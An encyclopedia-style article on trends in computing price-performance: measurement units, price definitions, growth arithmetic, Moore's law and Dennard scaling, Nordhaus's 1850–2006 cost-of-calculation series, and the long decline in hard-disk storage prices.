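# Trends in the price and performance of computing: storage costs, processing power per dollar, and forecasts of brain-equivalent hardware

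## How the price of computing is measured

The price-performance of computing is the amount of computing or storage that a dollar buys. It is measured in operations per second per dollar for a processor, and in bytes per dollar for a disk or memory chip. It has grown at compound rates since the 1940s, through vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. Economists follow it to separate growth in output from changes in price, and because cheap computing may raise the productivity of the firms that use it. Several forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have estimated how many operations per second would suffice to do what a human brain does, then extended the price curve to the year in which a machine of that speed would become affordable. These dates are no more reliable than the price curve, which depends on the measure of performance and the price used to calculate it.

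### Units of performance

The oldest unit is the time a machine takes to add. Nordhaus (2007) used it in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* for devices up to about 1944, because commercial machines before then did almost nothing but addition. Engineers measured the speed of the mainframes that followed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is a single step of a program. If a processor's clock ticks 100 million times a second and the average instruction takes four ticks, the machine runs at 25 MIPS. The weakness of MIPS is that instructions differ in how much they accomplish. Some early computers worked on 16 binary digits at a time, while later mainframes generally handled 64.

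For scientific work and AI, the usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) that a machine performs per second. MIPS and FLOP/s give different price trends. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015), a survey of earlier data sets, reports that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) used one collection of processor data and found that a dollar bought ten times as many MIPS every 5.6 years but ten times as many FLOP/s only every 7.7 years.

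A FLOP/s figure should also be given with its precision, the number of bits used to encode each number. The FP32 format uses 32 bits and FP16 uses 16, and a chip can generally do more operations per second on the shorter numbers. If a chip performs 100 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 200 trillion in FP16, a chart that switches from FP32 to FP16 halfway along will show a doubling that no new hardware produced. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart of graphics processors (GPUs, the parallel chips on which much AI work runs), uses only 32-bit figures, though according to its notes AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which gives the chip in this example 3,200 trillion bit-operations per second in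 either format.

Both series use peak performance, the highest speed that a chip's specification allows. A chip with 1,000 arithmetic units, each completing two operations per tick at 1.5 billion ticks a second, has a peak of 3 trillion FLOP/s. If the units spend 60% of their time waiting for data from memory, a program runs at 1.2 trillion FLOP/s. When memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, peak speed will therefore rise faster than the speed users obtain.

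Benchmarks measure a computer's performance by timing real programs. The best known for processors come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose test suite from 2000 included a chess program, a compiler and a car-crash simulation. SPEC publishes speed scores, which measure how quickly a machine completes one task, and rate scores, which measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. A chip with four cores (four processors on one piece of silicon) may take ten minutes to run one job and the same ten minutes to run four copies at once. Its rate score would then be four times that of a single-core chip with the same speed score.

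SPEC replaces its benchmark programs every few years, so analysts who want a long series have to link the versions using computers tested on both. If a computer scored 10 on the old suite and 2 on the new one, the analyst multiplies new scores by five. Coyle and Hampton (2023) linked three versions this way in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They caution that SPEC results come mainly from high-end servers, with few from personal computers or phones. Nordhaus objects that nobody weights the programs by their economic importance. He says an ideal index would track a changing mix of tasks and the price of each, but concludes that the data for it do not exist.

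Storage is simpler, since the byte has kept its meaning, although bytes per dollar leaves out how quickly a device delivers them.

All of these units describe parts of a computer. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?*, a post on a software-engineering blog, points out that cost per operation ignores storage, input and output, which account for most of the cost of some systems. The US consumer price index handles whole products with a quality-adjusted, or hedonic, method. Statisticians run a regression on the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature (processor speed, memory, disk space), and the index then counts a better machine at the same price as a price fall. Nordhaus rejected this method for his long series because, according to Coyle and Hampton, it values a fixed list of features linearly, while the features that determine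 performance change over the decades.

### Kinds of price

The release price is what the maker asks when a product first goes on sale. It is often the only price on record for an old machine, but it doesn't reflect later discounts. The street price is what shops and online sellers charge on a given day, so it reflects both discounts and shortages. In practice, the two get mixed. Coyle and Hampton wanted release prices and took figures from three websites. Contributors had entered the prices on two of the sites, and the third seemed to collect its prices from Amazon and eBay. Coyle and Hampton averaged the figures where the sites disagreed.

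Grace (2017) looked up recent hardware prices for AI Impacts and found conflicting numbers everywhere. She said that large errors matter little in a chart that spans ten or fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but can completely hide several years of recent progress.

A computer's purchase price covers its whole life, so some authors convert it into a cost per hour of use. Nordhaus assumes a real interest rate of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer then costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, to which he adds estimates of operating costs. Cloud rental prices are already hourly, but they also have to cover electricity, cooling, buildings and the owner's profit. Our World in Data's chart excludes running costs.

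Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices them at production cost, which is what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. It prices Nvidia's chips, which accounted for most of the spending on AI chips between 2023 and 2025, at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the Google and Amazon chips look cheaper by comparison. Its prices cover only the chip's card or module, not the rest of the server.

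Any price series that covers more than a few years should be in constant dollars, which are prices adjusted for general inflation to the money of one year. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. But $30,000 at the start of 2023 had the buying power of roughly $32,500 at the end of 2025, so the price fell by about 20% in constant 2025 dollars. Across all the AI chips in its data, the adjustment raises Epoch AI's growth rate from 45% to 49% a year. The change is small over three years, but over a century, inflation of 3% a year multiplies general prices by 19.

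The results also depend on the index used to adjust for inflation. Epoch AI uses consumer prices, and Coyle and Hampton use the price index for gross domestic product. Nordhaus also divides by wages, which shows how the cost of computation has changed relative to the cost of the labour it can replace. He objects that general price indexes already include computer prices, so dividing by them puts computer prices in both the numerator and the denominator. His estimate of the total gain since 1850 is ten times larger when he uses wages instead of general prices.

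### Cheapest product, average product, average dollar

An analyst has to decide which of the many products on sale at any date the curve should follow, and the choice can change the result considerably. In Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025, with the H100's performance per dollar set at 1, Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 stood at 1.8 and 2.3, Amazon's Trainium2 at 4.4 and Google's TPU v6e at 5.9. A curve that follows the best chip would use 5.9, while one that follows the plain average of the five would use 3.1. Weighting by spending lowers the average to 2.3, because spending on the two newer Nvidia chips came to about $47.5 billion in the quarter, against $3 billion for the Amazon and Google chips together.

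A curve through the best product at each date shows what the technology makes possible, but each point depends on a single product, so one doubtful entry can distort it. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying unsuccessfully to verify the 2015 figure in Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware able to reach a billion FLOP/s. The listed price was less than a tenth of any its researchers had found. An average over products is less sensitive to single entries, but it gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a bestseller. An average weighted by spending shows what buyers received for their money. It can rise in a quarter with no new products because buyers have switched from older products to last year's.

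### The arithmetic of compound growth

If price-performance grows at an annual rate *g*, after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting level. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The time to grow tenfold is ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*), which is always 3.32 times the doubling time. At 49% a year, for instance, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold every 5.8 years.

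| Time to a factor of ten | Doubling time | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Yearly fall in price per unit of computing | Natural-log rate per year | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 years | 78% | 44% | 0.58 | 100,000 times |
| 5 years | 1.5 years | 58% | 37% | 0.46 | 10,000 times |
| 8 years | 2.4 years | 33% | 25% | 0.29 | 320 times |
| 12 years | 3.6 years | 21% | 17% | 0.19 | 46 times |

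The last column shows why forecasters argue over rates that look fairly close. Grace tentatively concluded that the time for computing per dollar to grow tenfold had lengthened from about four years to about twelve. After two decades at the slower rate, a forecaster who still assumed four years would overestimate computing per dollar by a factor of more than 2,000.

The third and fourth columns describe the same change in two ways, and writers often quote one as if it were the other. The Shape of Code cites an index by the economist Robert Gordon in which quality-adjusted mainframe prices fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983, and gives the rate as 23% a year. That is the growth in how much computing a dollar bought, which corresponds to a fall in price of about 19% a year.

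Logarithmic rates also cause confusion, and Nordhaus reports all his growth rates in this form. A natural-log rate is the slope of the natural logarithm of the price plotted against time. It nearly equals the ordinary percentage change when changes are small, but not at the rates common in computing. In Nordhaus's table, the cost of computing falls by 74.2% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s. Since *e*^−0.742 is 0.476, the price at the end of each year was 47.6% of the price at its start, an ordinary fall of 52%. A dollar bought 1/0.476, or 2.10, times as much as a year earlier, an increase of 110%. Someone who read the 74.2% as an ordinary fall would conclude that a dollar bought nearly four times as much each year.

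Logarithmic rates are useful because they add up across periods and because a rise and a fall of the same size cancel, whereas in percentage terms a 50% fall undoes a 100% rise. Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms, so a slope of 0.25 a year means a factor of ten in four years. Multiplying their slopes by 2.30 converts them to natural-log rates.

To estimate a rate, analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithms of the data. Nordhaus, and later Coyle and Hampton, allow the slope to change at dates fixed in advance (2005 and 2015 in Coyle and Hampton). The results are sensitive to the dates chosen, and short series give imprecise estimates. Epoch AI's estimate from twelve quarters of data has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% growth a year, equivalent to a tenfold increase in 4.5 to 7.5 years.

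### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, though people often use the name for the whole decline in computing prices. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but beyond some point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he projected 65,000 by 1975. He had only five data points, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts, and in 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

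The article did forecast that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to manufacture. This does not give the price of a calculation, because operations per second per dollar equal transistors per dollar multiplied by operations per second per transistor. Moore's count bears only on transistors per dollar, and only if the price of a chip does not rise with its number of transistors. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) notes that the popular press wrongly gave Moore's name to a combination of his law, better chip design and Dennard scaling, a separate regularity. In Coyle and Hampton's data, processor performance grew more slowly than a doubling every two years in every period they examined.

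Dennard scaling made each transistor faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues set out the rules in a 1974 paper, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. Shrinking a transistor's length and width by 30% halves its area, so twice as many fit on the chip. If the voltage also falls by 30%, the smaller transistor switches in 30% less time, which allows a clock about 40% faster. The transistor's power is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), the clock frequency and the square of the voltage. These change by factors of 0.7, 1.43 and 0.49, so the power falls by about half. The chip then has twice as many transistors, each drawing half the power, and its total power stays the same.

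The scheme depended on the falling voltage, and in the 2000s the voltage stopped falling much below one volt. Transistors need a minimum voltage to switch, and current leaks through them even when they are off. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) adds that leakage became serious once the insulating layer inside the transistor was thinner than about seven atoms. With the voltage fixed, the calculation above becomes 0.7 × 1.43 × 1, so each transistor draws as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many transistors draws twice the power. Even if the clock speed is also held constant, the chip's power rises by 40% per generation.

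Clock speeds consequently levelled off near 4 billion ticks a second, and in 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, because of the power problem, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) reports. Estimates of when Dennard scaling ended range from 2004 to 2007. Coyle and Hampton choose 2004, as does *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), which also explains that the industry turned to multiple cores because several slower cores at a lower voltage can do the same work with less energy, provided the program divides easily among them. Transistor counts kept rising, and makers used the extra transistors to add cores. In the SPEC data, growth in the speed scores, which reflect a single task, slowed from about 2005, while the rate scores kept growing at their earlier pace for roughly another ten years.

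## The cost of a calculation from 1850 to 2006: Nordhaus's series

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated the cost of a calculation from about 1850, when clerks added up ledgers by hand, to 2006. He found at least minimal data on price and speed for 253 devices, from the abacus to the Dell personal computer. The published paper followed two drafts. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) already reported the main findings, and a revision (Nordhaus 2002) listed 187 machines, with the rating he gave each and the formula he used.

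### A common scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus used a different measure of speed for each era and linked them, because no single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer. His unit of computer power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

For the earliest machines, Nordhaus relied on the time they took to add. In 1909 Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, published a column of figures that a clerk earning eight dollars a week could list and add in nine minutes. With a Burroughs machine, the same clerk took a minute and a half, six times as fast. The abacus was harder to rate. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers on an abacus, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. On that evidence, a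 champion with an abacus was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand. But Nordhaus also looked at the Japanese licensing examinations of the 1950s, where the lowest grade required a speed only about 10% faster than hand calculation. Many early machines could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition.

To compare adding machines with computers he used a formula by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had collected data on computers in order to forecast when they would match the brain. Moravec defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second:

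power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

Memory and word length (the size of the numbers a machine handles at once) are in bits, and times are in seconds. The numerator approximates the information in one operation, as the mathematician Claude Shannon defined information, so a result that is harder to predict carries more of it. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming a machine does seven additions for every multiplication.

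The formula gives the clerk a power of almost exactly one. A decimal digit is worth 3.32 bits, so a five-digit number has 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus assumed the clerk had a memory of one digit. The numerator is therefore 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, and the denominator is (49 + 80)/8 = 16.1 seconds.

Nordhaus's 2002 draft lists ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army acquired in 1946, with ten-digit words (33.2 bits), 660 bits of memory, and a speed of 5,000 additions or 385 multiplications a second. The numerator is therefore 6 + 9.4 + 16.6, or 32.0. An addition took 0.0002 seconds and a multiplication 0.0026, so the denominator is 0.0005 seconds and the power about 64,000 units. The information per operation only doubled between the clerk and ENIAC, while the time per operation fell by a factor of about 32,000. Because memory enters as a logarithm, a thousand times as much memory adds only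 ten points to the numerator. In practice the formula measures how fast a machine adds and multiplies. It leaves out every other instruction and any improvement in software.

For machines from the 1940s to about 1972, Nordhaus also had an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Knight had timed five kinds of operation, including division and logical steps, and weighted them by how often they occurred in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM computers of the day. In the simplified form that the 2002 draft gives, his index is proportional to the square root of

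(word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)

Input-output time matters because a payroll computer could spend much of its day reading cards and printing. Knight's underlying data have disappeared, so nobody can check his weights. In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus combined the two formulas for 34 machines by taking the geometric mean of their ratings. ENIAC's combined rating was about 40,000 times that of a clerk.

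For computers from the 1980s on, Nordhaus could use ratings in MIPS and, later, the SPEC benchmarks. By convention, the VAX-11/780, a Digital Equipment Corporation computer from the late 1970s, counts as a one-MIPS machine. Testers rated other computers by how many times faster than the VAX they ran Dhrystone, a short test program from 1984. Nordhaus equated the VAX with about 150 million clerks, so a personal computer 2,000 times as fast equals 300 billion clerks. He took most of the ratings for this era from John McCallum, who had published prices and speeds of computers up to 2003 online, and he rated later machines himself.

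### From speed to cost

At one unit of computing power, a million standard computations take a million seconds, or 278 hours. Nordhaus put the cost of that much clerical work at $458, which implies a wage of $1.65 an hour, both in 2006 dollars.

For machines, Nordhaus charges 20% of the purchase price a year for capital (10% interest and 10% depreciation), spread over 2,000 hours. ENIAC cost about $487,000, so its capital charge was $48.70 an hour. It did 64,000 standard computations a second, or 230 million an hour. The capital cost of a million computations was therefore 21 cents in 1946 dollars, or less than two dollars in 2006 dollars. This excludes staff and electricity.

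The assumptions are crude, and Nordhaus changed one of them between versions. The 2002 draft assumes depreciation of 20% a year, which makes the annual capital cost 30% of the purchase price instead of 20%. This raises the capital cost of every machine by half, so it has little effect on how fast costs fell from one generation of machines to the next. It affects the comparison with the clerk more, because the clerk has hardly any capital cost.

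### The size and timing of the fall

The price of a million computations fell from about $500 in 1850 to $6 × 10⁻¹¹ in 2006, a factor of about 7 trillion after adjusting for inflation. Speed rose by a factor of 2 trillion. The price fell by a larger factor because an hour on a personal computer in 2006 cost less than a third as much as an hour of a clerk's time in 1850. Nordhaus puts the gain in constant dollars at about 2 trillion in his conclusion, but his summary table gives that figure for speed alone.

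Nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War. A statistical test for a change in the trend gave 1944 as the most likely date, though the data could not distinguish it from neighbouring years with much confidence. The 2002 draft had placed the break at 1940. The first column of figures in the following table comes from Nordhaus's regression, which allowed the trend to change every ten years from 1945. The other two convert his logarithmic rates into ordinary growth rates and the time computing per dollar took to grow tenfold.

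| Period | Fall in price per year (natural log) | Growth in computing per dollar per year | Time to a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | about 380 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 57% | 5.1 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 53% | 5.4 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 44% | 6.3 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 24% | 10.7 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 110% | 3.1 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 84% | 3.8 years |

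The price of a calculation was already falling by 45% a year in the decade when computers ran on vacuum tubes. Moore's law cannot explain that part of the decline, because no one had yet made an integrated circuit.

Nordhaus's drafts and final paper give different average growth rates since the war, mostly because they use different units. The 2001 draft gave 55% a year, the 2002 draft about 49%, and the final 2007 paper 45%. The 2002 rate is ordinary annual growth, and the 2001 rate appears to be as well. The 2007 rate is logarithmic and corresponds to ordinary annual growth of 57%.

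Nordhaus could not establish when or why progress slowed. He wrote that it was slow only in the 1970s, but the 22% rate in his regression is for 1975–85. When he compared the typical machine of each decade instead, the slowdown began in the 1960s, and in the 2002 draft it lasted from 1960 to 1980. Statistically, the evidence for a slowdown after 1975 is borderline (a change of 15 percentage points with a standard error of 8), but the accelerations after 1945 and 1985 are beyond reasonable doubt.

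One possible cause of the slowdown is how Nordhaus joined his measures of performance. Around 1980 he switched from the formulas of Moravec and Knight to MIPS tests, and an error at the join would look like a change in growth. The 2002 draft contains an error of this kind. Its scale defines the VAX-11/780 as 1, but its list of machines rates the same computer at 6.4, the average of the two formulas. The list rates a later model, the VAX-11/785, at only 1.7, because Nordhaus used McCallum's figure for it. If he overrated the machines of the 1970s by a factor of six relative to those of the 1980s, measured growth over the ten years in between would be 18 percentage points a year too low, about the size of the whole slowdown.

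By 2007 Nordhaus had evidently rescaled the series. A 1.7 GHz Dell was 75 billion times as powerful as a clerk in the draft, and one of the same speed was 410 billion times as powerful in the final paper. The slow decade remained, so either the rescaling left some of the error in place or progress really did slow down. Small home computers also entered the sample in these years, which helps explain why the median machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s. But a shift to smaller machines need not slow the fall in price per operation.

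### How reliable the series is

The figures before 1945 are the weakest. With Eric Weese's help, Nordhaus collected performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Published estimates of the speed of early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, and the prices can be even less certain. For the Z1, which Konrad Zuse built in Germany in 1938, the 2002 draft uses the cost of a 1989 reconstruction because the original cost is unknown. For EDSAC, a Cambridge University computer of 1949, Nordhaus could determine only that it cost between £2,500 and $1 million, and he adopted Moravec's figure of $100,000.

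An error of a factor of three over the 45 years before 1945 would change the annual rate by 2.4 percentage points, four times the trend Nordhaus found for that period, so it is unclear how much progress there was before the war. Nordhaus estimated that the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimated a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940.

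Performance is hard to measure for recent machines because benchmarks give different results. Nordhaus and Weese compared two benchmarks made up of ordinary office programs, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, on the same 30 computers from late 1998 to late 1999. Performance per dollar rose by 38% a year on SYSmark98 and by 24% on WorldBench. The results diverged even for the same version of Excel, and the organisations behind the tests could not explain why. The difference in growth rates is weak evidence, since the data cover only eleven months and both estimates have standard errors of about 20 percentage points. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose by 52% a year on WorldBench and by 62% in Nordhaus's own series (both logarithmic rates), with standard errors of only two or three points. Over ten years that gap compounds to a factor of 2.7, so people who used their computers for letters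 and spreadsheets probably gained less than his series implies.

Nordhaus also worried that small errors at each join might have accumulated over a chain that spans twelve orders of magnitude. To check, he compared a modern computer directly with a clerk. His colleague Ray Fair ran a short program on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell, which performed a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Using Moravec's formula with these timings, Nordhaus reported that the Dell was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a clerk, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained series.

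The agreement may be less close than that. The 2002 draft describes a Dell of this speed as having 32-bit words and 256 megabytes of memory, and with those values the printed timings give only about 1.5 × 10¹¹. Even so, a threefold discrepancy since 1945 would change the growth rate by less than two percentage points a year. But the check is narrower than the series because it covers only addition and multiplication.

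Nordhaus's series would look much the same for a user who only wanted to add, because his measure of power rose at very nearly the same rate as addition speed from 1900 to 1978. For a user who wants modern capabilities such as image recognition, the price must have fallen further, since no amount of money could have bought them in 1900. Nordhaus concluded that his series, if anything, understates the fall in price.

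The price he used also covers more than calculation. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel processor, and the rest of the price paid for the disk, case, software and other components. He estimated that if calculation accounted for the whole price of a computer in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005, excluding the other components would raise the annual decline from 45% to 48%. Official US price indexes for computers, which use a different method, fall much more slowly than his series.

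Supercomputers offered less speed per dollar. IBM's Blue Horizon had a list price of $50 million in 2002, or about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s. Nordhaus calculated that this was 34 times the price of the same speed in a 2004 Dell. Falling prices over those two years account for a factor of about three, which leaves a roughly tenfold gap.

### Other long series and their common sources

AI Impacts compared the results of Nordhaus's first draft with those of several other authors who measured the price of processing over many decades. The table adds Nordhaus's 2007 version and Moravec's own estimate.

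| Series | Period | Unit | Time to a factor of ten | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1945–2006 | standard computations | 5.1 years | Moravec, Knight, McCallum, US Army manuals |
| Moravec | 1940–1980 | MIPS | 6.7 years | his own collection |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | since the 1940s | MIPS | 5.6 years | McCallum |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | since the 1940s | FLOP/s | 7.7 years | McCallum |
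| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1940–2014 | MIPS | 5.2 years | Koh and Magee, who drew largely on Moravec |

Sandberg and Bostrom made their estimates for a study of what it would take to simulate a human brain on a computer. They resampled their data to see how much the results depended on individual machines, and obtained 95% confidence intervals of 5.3 to 5.9 years for MIPS and 6.5 to 9.2 years for FLOP/s. The intervals do not overlap, so the slower growth in floating-point speed is probably real. They too found a slowdown, in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by tenfold growth every 3.5 years.

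Koh and Magee published their data in 2006 as part of a collection on information technology that also covered storage and communications. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended the computing series to 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, their post, classed computations per dollar as still growing exponentially, unlike processor clock speeds. In their data, computing per dollar grew tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014, although AI Impacts noticed what looked like a sharp decline in the last few years of that period.

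The Wikipedia list, which includes a 2015 figure that AI Impacts could not verify, implies a tenfold improvement every 3.9 years. AI Impacts gave the list little weight in judging the long-run trend because only two of its entries predate 1990. It preferred Sandberg and Bostrom's rate for FLOP/s, and settled on a tenfold improvement roughly every five years for MIPS.

The three studies that found growth of a factor of ten every five or six years share much of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In Nordhaus's 2002 draft, which states the origin of each rating, 89 of the 187 machines have a rating taken directly from Moravec, and another 62 have ratings that depend wholly or partly on Moravec's formula. Nordhaus found that Moravec had documented little of his data and that some of it was wrong, so he tried to verify it against original sources. He could not always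 do so. In a note to the draft, he calls the price of one early computer "highly suspect" because it came from Moravec, but he kept it in the series. Koh and Magee took most of their figures from the same collection, and Muehlhauser and Rieber inherited them.

Sandberg and Bostrom's data come from McCallum, whom Nordhaus also used, and do not seem to come directly from Moravec. AI Impacts suspected that even the series without a visible link drew on similar sources. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's well-known chart of twentieth-century computing is not independent either, since his list of sources for it, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, includes Moravec's data file and one of Moravec's books. Five or six published curves thus rest mainly on two collections of data, Moravec's and McCallum's, and Nordhaus drew on both.

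In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested whether growth at one constant rate could describe Koh and Magee's data, and rejected this for all six trends they examined. Their result agrees with the break that Nordhaus found in the 1940s, but the computing data come largely from Moravec, so it is a second analysis of much the same machines.

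Errors in the shared data matter less over longer periods. If every price from the late 1940s were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the average rate since 1945 would change by about four percentage points, and the time to grow tenfold would be 4.7 or 5.6 years instead of 5.1. No plausible error in Moravec's or McCallum's figures could therefore mean that the post-war decline was much slower. Over a single decade, however, an error of only a factor of three would change the rate by 11 points a year.

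This is why authors who share much of their data can still disagree about the 1970s. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, described computing power as doubling every two years throughout the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, then every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. His rate until 1980 is equivalent to a factor of ten every 6.6 years, with no slowdown, whereas Nordhaus found that the pace had dropped by half.

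## Hard disks: seventy years of cheaper storage and the slowdown after 2010

A hard disk stores data as magnetised spots on spinning platters, which a head on a moving arm writes and reads. IBM announced the first such drive, the IBM 350, in September 1956 and began shipping production units in November 1957. Long-run charts of storage prices start with this drive. Popular accounts give it a capacity of five megabytes and a price of $50,000, or $10,000 per megabyte. Gardner (2018), in *Myths About IBM RAMAC, First HDD*, argues that both figures are too high. The two errors nearly cancel, so the price per megabyte is still roughly right.

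The drive held five million characters of six bits each, or 3.75 megabytes in modern eight-bit bytes. The price is harder to establish because IBM mostly rented its machines. A 1961 US Army survey lists a purchase price of $34,500 at Boeing's Wichita plant and several rentals at $650 a month. Gardner checks the purchase price against the rent in *More on First HDD IBM RAMAC*. A comparable later IBM drive sold for 53 times its monthly rent, which would put the IBM 350 at about $34,450. The corrected price is $9,200 per megabyte, only 8% below the popular figure.

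### McCallum's price list

John McCallum, who compiled the computer prices used in several of the long processing series, also kept a list of disk prices from 1956 to 2024. Most published charts of storage costs draw on this list, and an early version is one of the sources for Kurzweil's chart *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar*.

McCallum generally recorded the price and capacity of the lowest-priced drive for which he found a price at each date, according to his own description, which Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) reproduces. He also included floppy disk drives, which cost more per byte, because their low unit price made disk storage affordable for ordinary buyers. He compiled the list alone and could record only the prices he came across. It has prices for only ten of the years between 1956 and 1979.

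Our World in Data converts McCallum's figures to 2020 dollars per terabyte, using the US consumer price index, and ends the series in 2023. It reports a fall of almost ten orders of magnitude since the 1950s. The inflation adjustment accounts for nearly one of those ten, because consumer prices rose about 9.5-fold between 1956 and 2020.

According to the note on a copy of the chart in HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023), each year shows the lowest price recorded up to that year, so the curve can't rise. If disks become more expensive, it stays flat until the price falls below the previous low. It would therefore not show the price increases that began in late 2025.

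Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a data project that continues McCallum's list, removes the floppy drives and one multi-disk system that cost four to six times as much per byte as single drives of the same months. From mid-2024 it adds the cheapest new consumer drive that Amazon itself offered each month. Stanford cautions that these are listed prices, and that nobody has confirmed a sale at any of them.

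A series that uses only the lowest price per megabyte can understate what buyers of smaller drives paid. *Historical Notes about the Cost of Hard Drive Storage Space*, a separate collection of advertisements, lists retail offers from 1980 to 2004, many of them from newspapers and shops in Nova Scotia. In May 1988 one seller offered a 250-megabyte drive for $3,995, or $16 per megabyte, and a 20-megabyte drive for $799, or $40 per megabyte. A lowest-price series would use the $16 figure, although a buyer with $800 could afford only the smaller drive, at $40 per megabyte.

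A single sale can also set the lowest price on the list for months. In August 2002 a 100-gigabyte drive dropped from 230 to 180 Canadian dollars within three weeks, which brought the cost with tax to $2.07 per gigabyte. The best offers in September were around $2.60, and the list has nothing cheaper than the August sale until October 2003. Sales like this make McCallum's list a poor guide to year-to-year price changes.

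### Prices and rates of decline

The table's 2015 figure is McCallum's, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015). The 1990 and 2010 figures come from DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a college lecturer's dated notes on what storage cost him. The 2022 figure is the average price the backup company Backblaze paid, from its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*. The 2025 price is the least reliable because it comes from one comment in *Disk Prices* (2025), an online discussion of a price-comparison site. The last column adjusts each price for inflation using the consumer price index, and the 2000 entry is also converted from Canadian dollars.

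| Year | Drive or purchase | Price per terabyte at the time | In 2020 dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | IBM 350, 3.75 MB | $9.2 billion | $85 billion | Gardner |
| 1980 | Morrow Designs, 26 MB | $192 million | $600 million | *Historical Notes* |
| 1990 | 200 MB drive | $5 million | $10 million | DigiPen |
| 2000 | Maxtor, 30.7 GB | $4,700 | $7,100 | *Historical Notes* |
| 2010 | typical price in April | $90 | $107 | DigiPen |
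| 2015 | cheapest drive in May | $32 | $35 | AI Impacts |
| 2022 | bulk purchases in November | $14.40 | $13 | Backblaze |
| 2025 | Seagate, 28 TB, in October | $17 | $14 | *Disk Prices* |

These prices imply very different rates in different periods, again in constant dollars:

| Period | Growth in bytes per dollar per year | Fall in price per year | Time to a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1990 | 32% | 24% | 8.3 years |
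| 1990–2000 | 104% | 51% | 3.2 years |
| 2000–2010 | 54% | 35% | 5.3 years |
| 2010–2022 | 18% | 16% | 14 years |

Over 1990–2010 as a whole, storage per dollar grew by 78% a year, more than four times the rate since.

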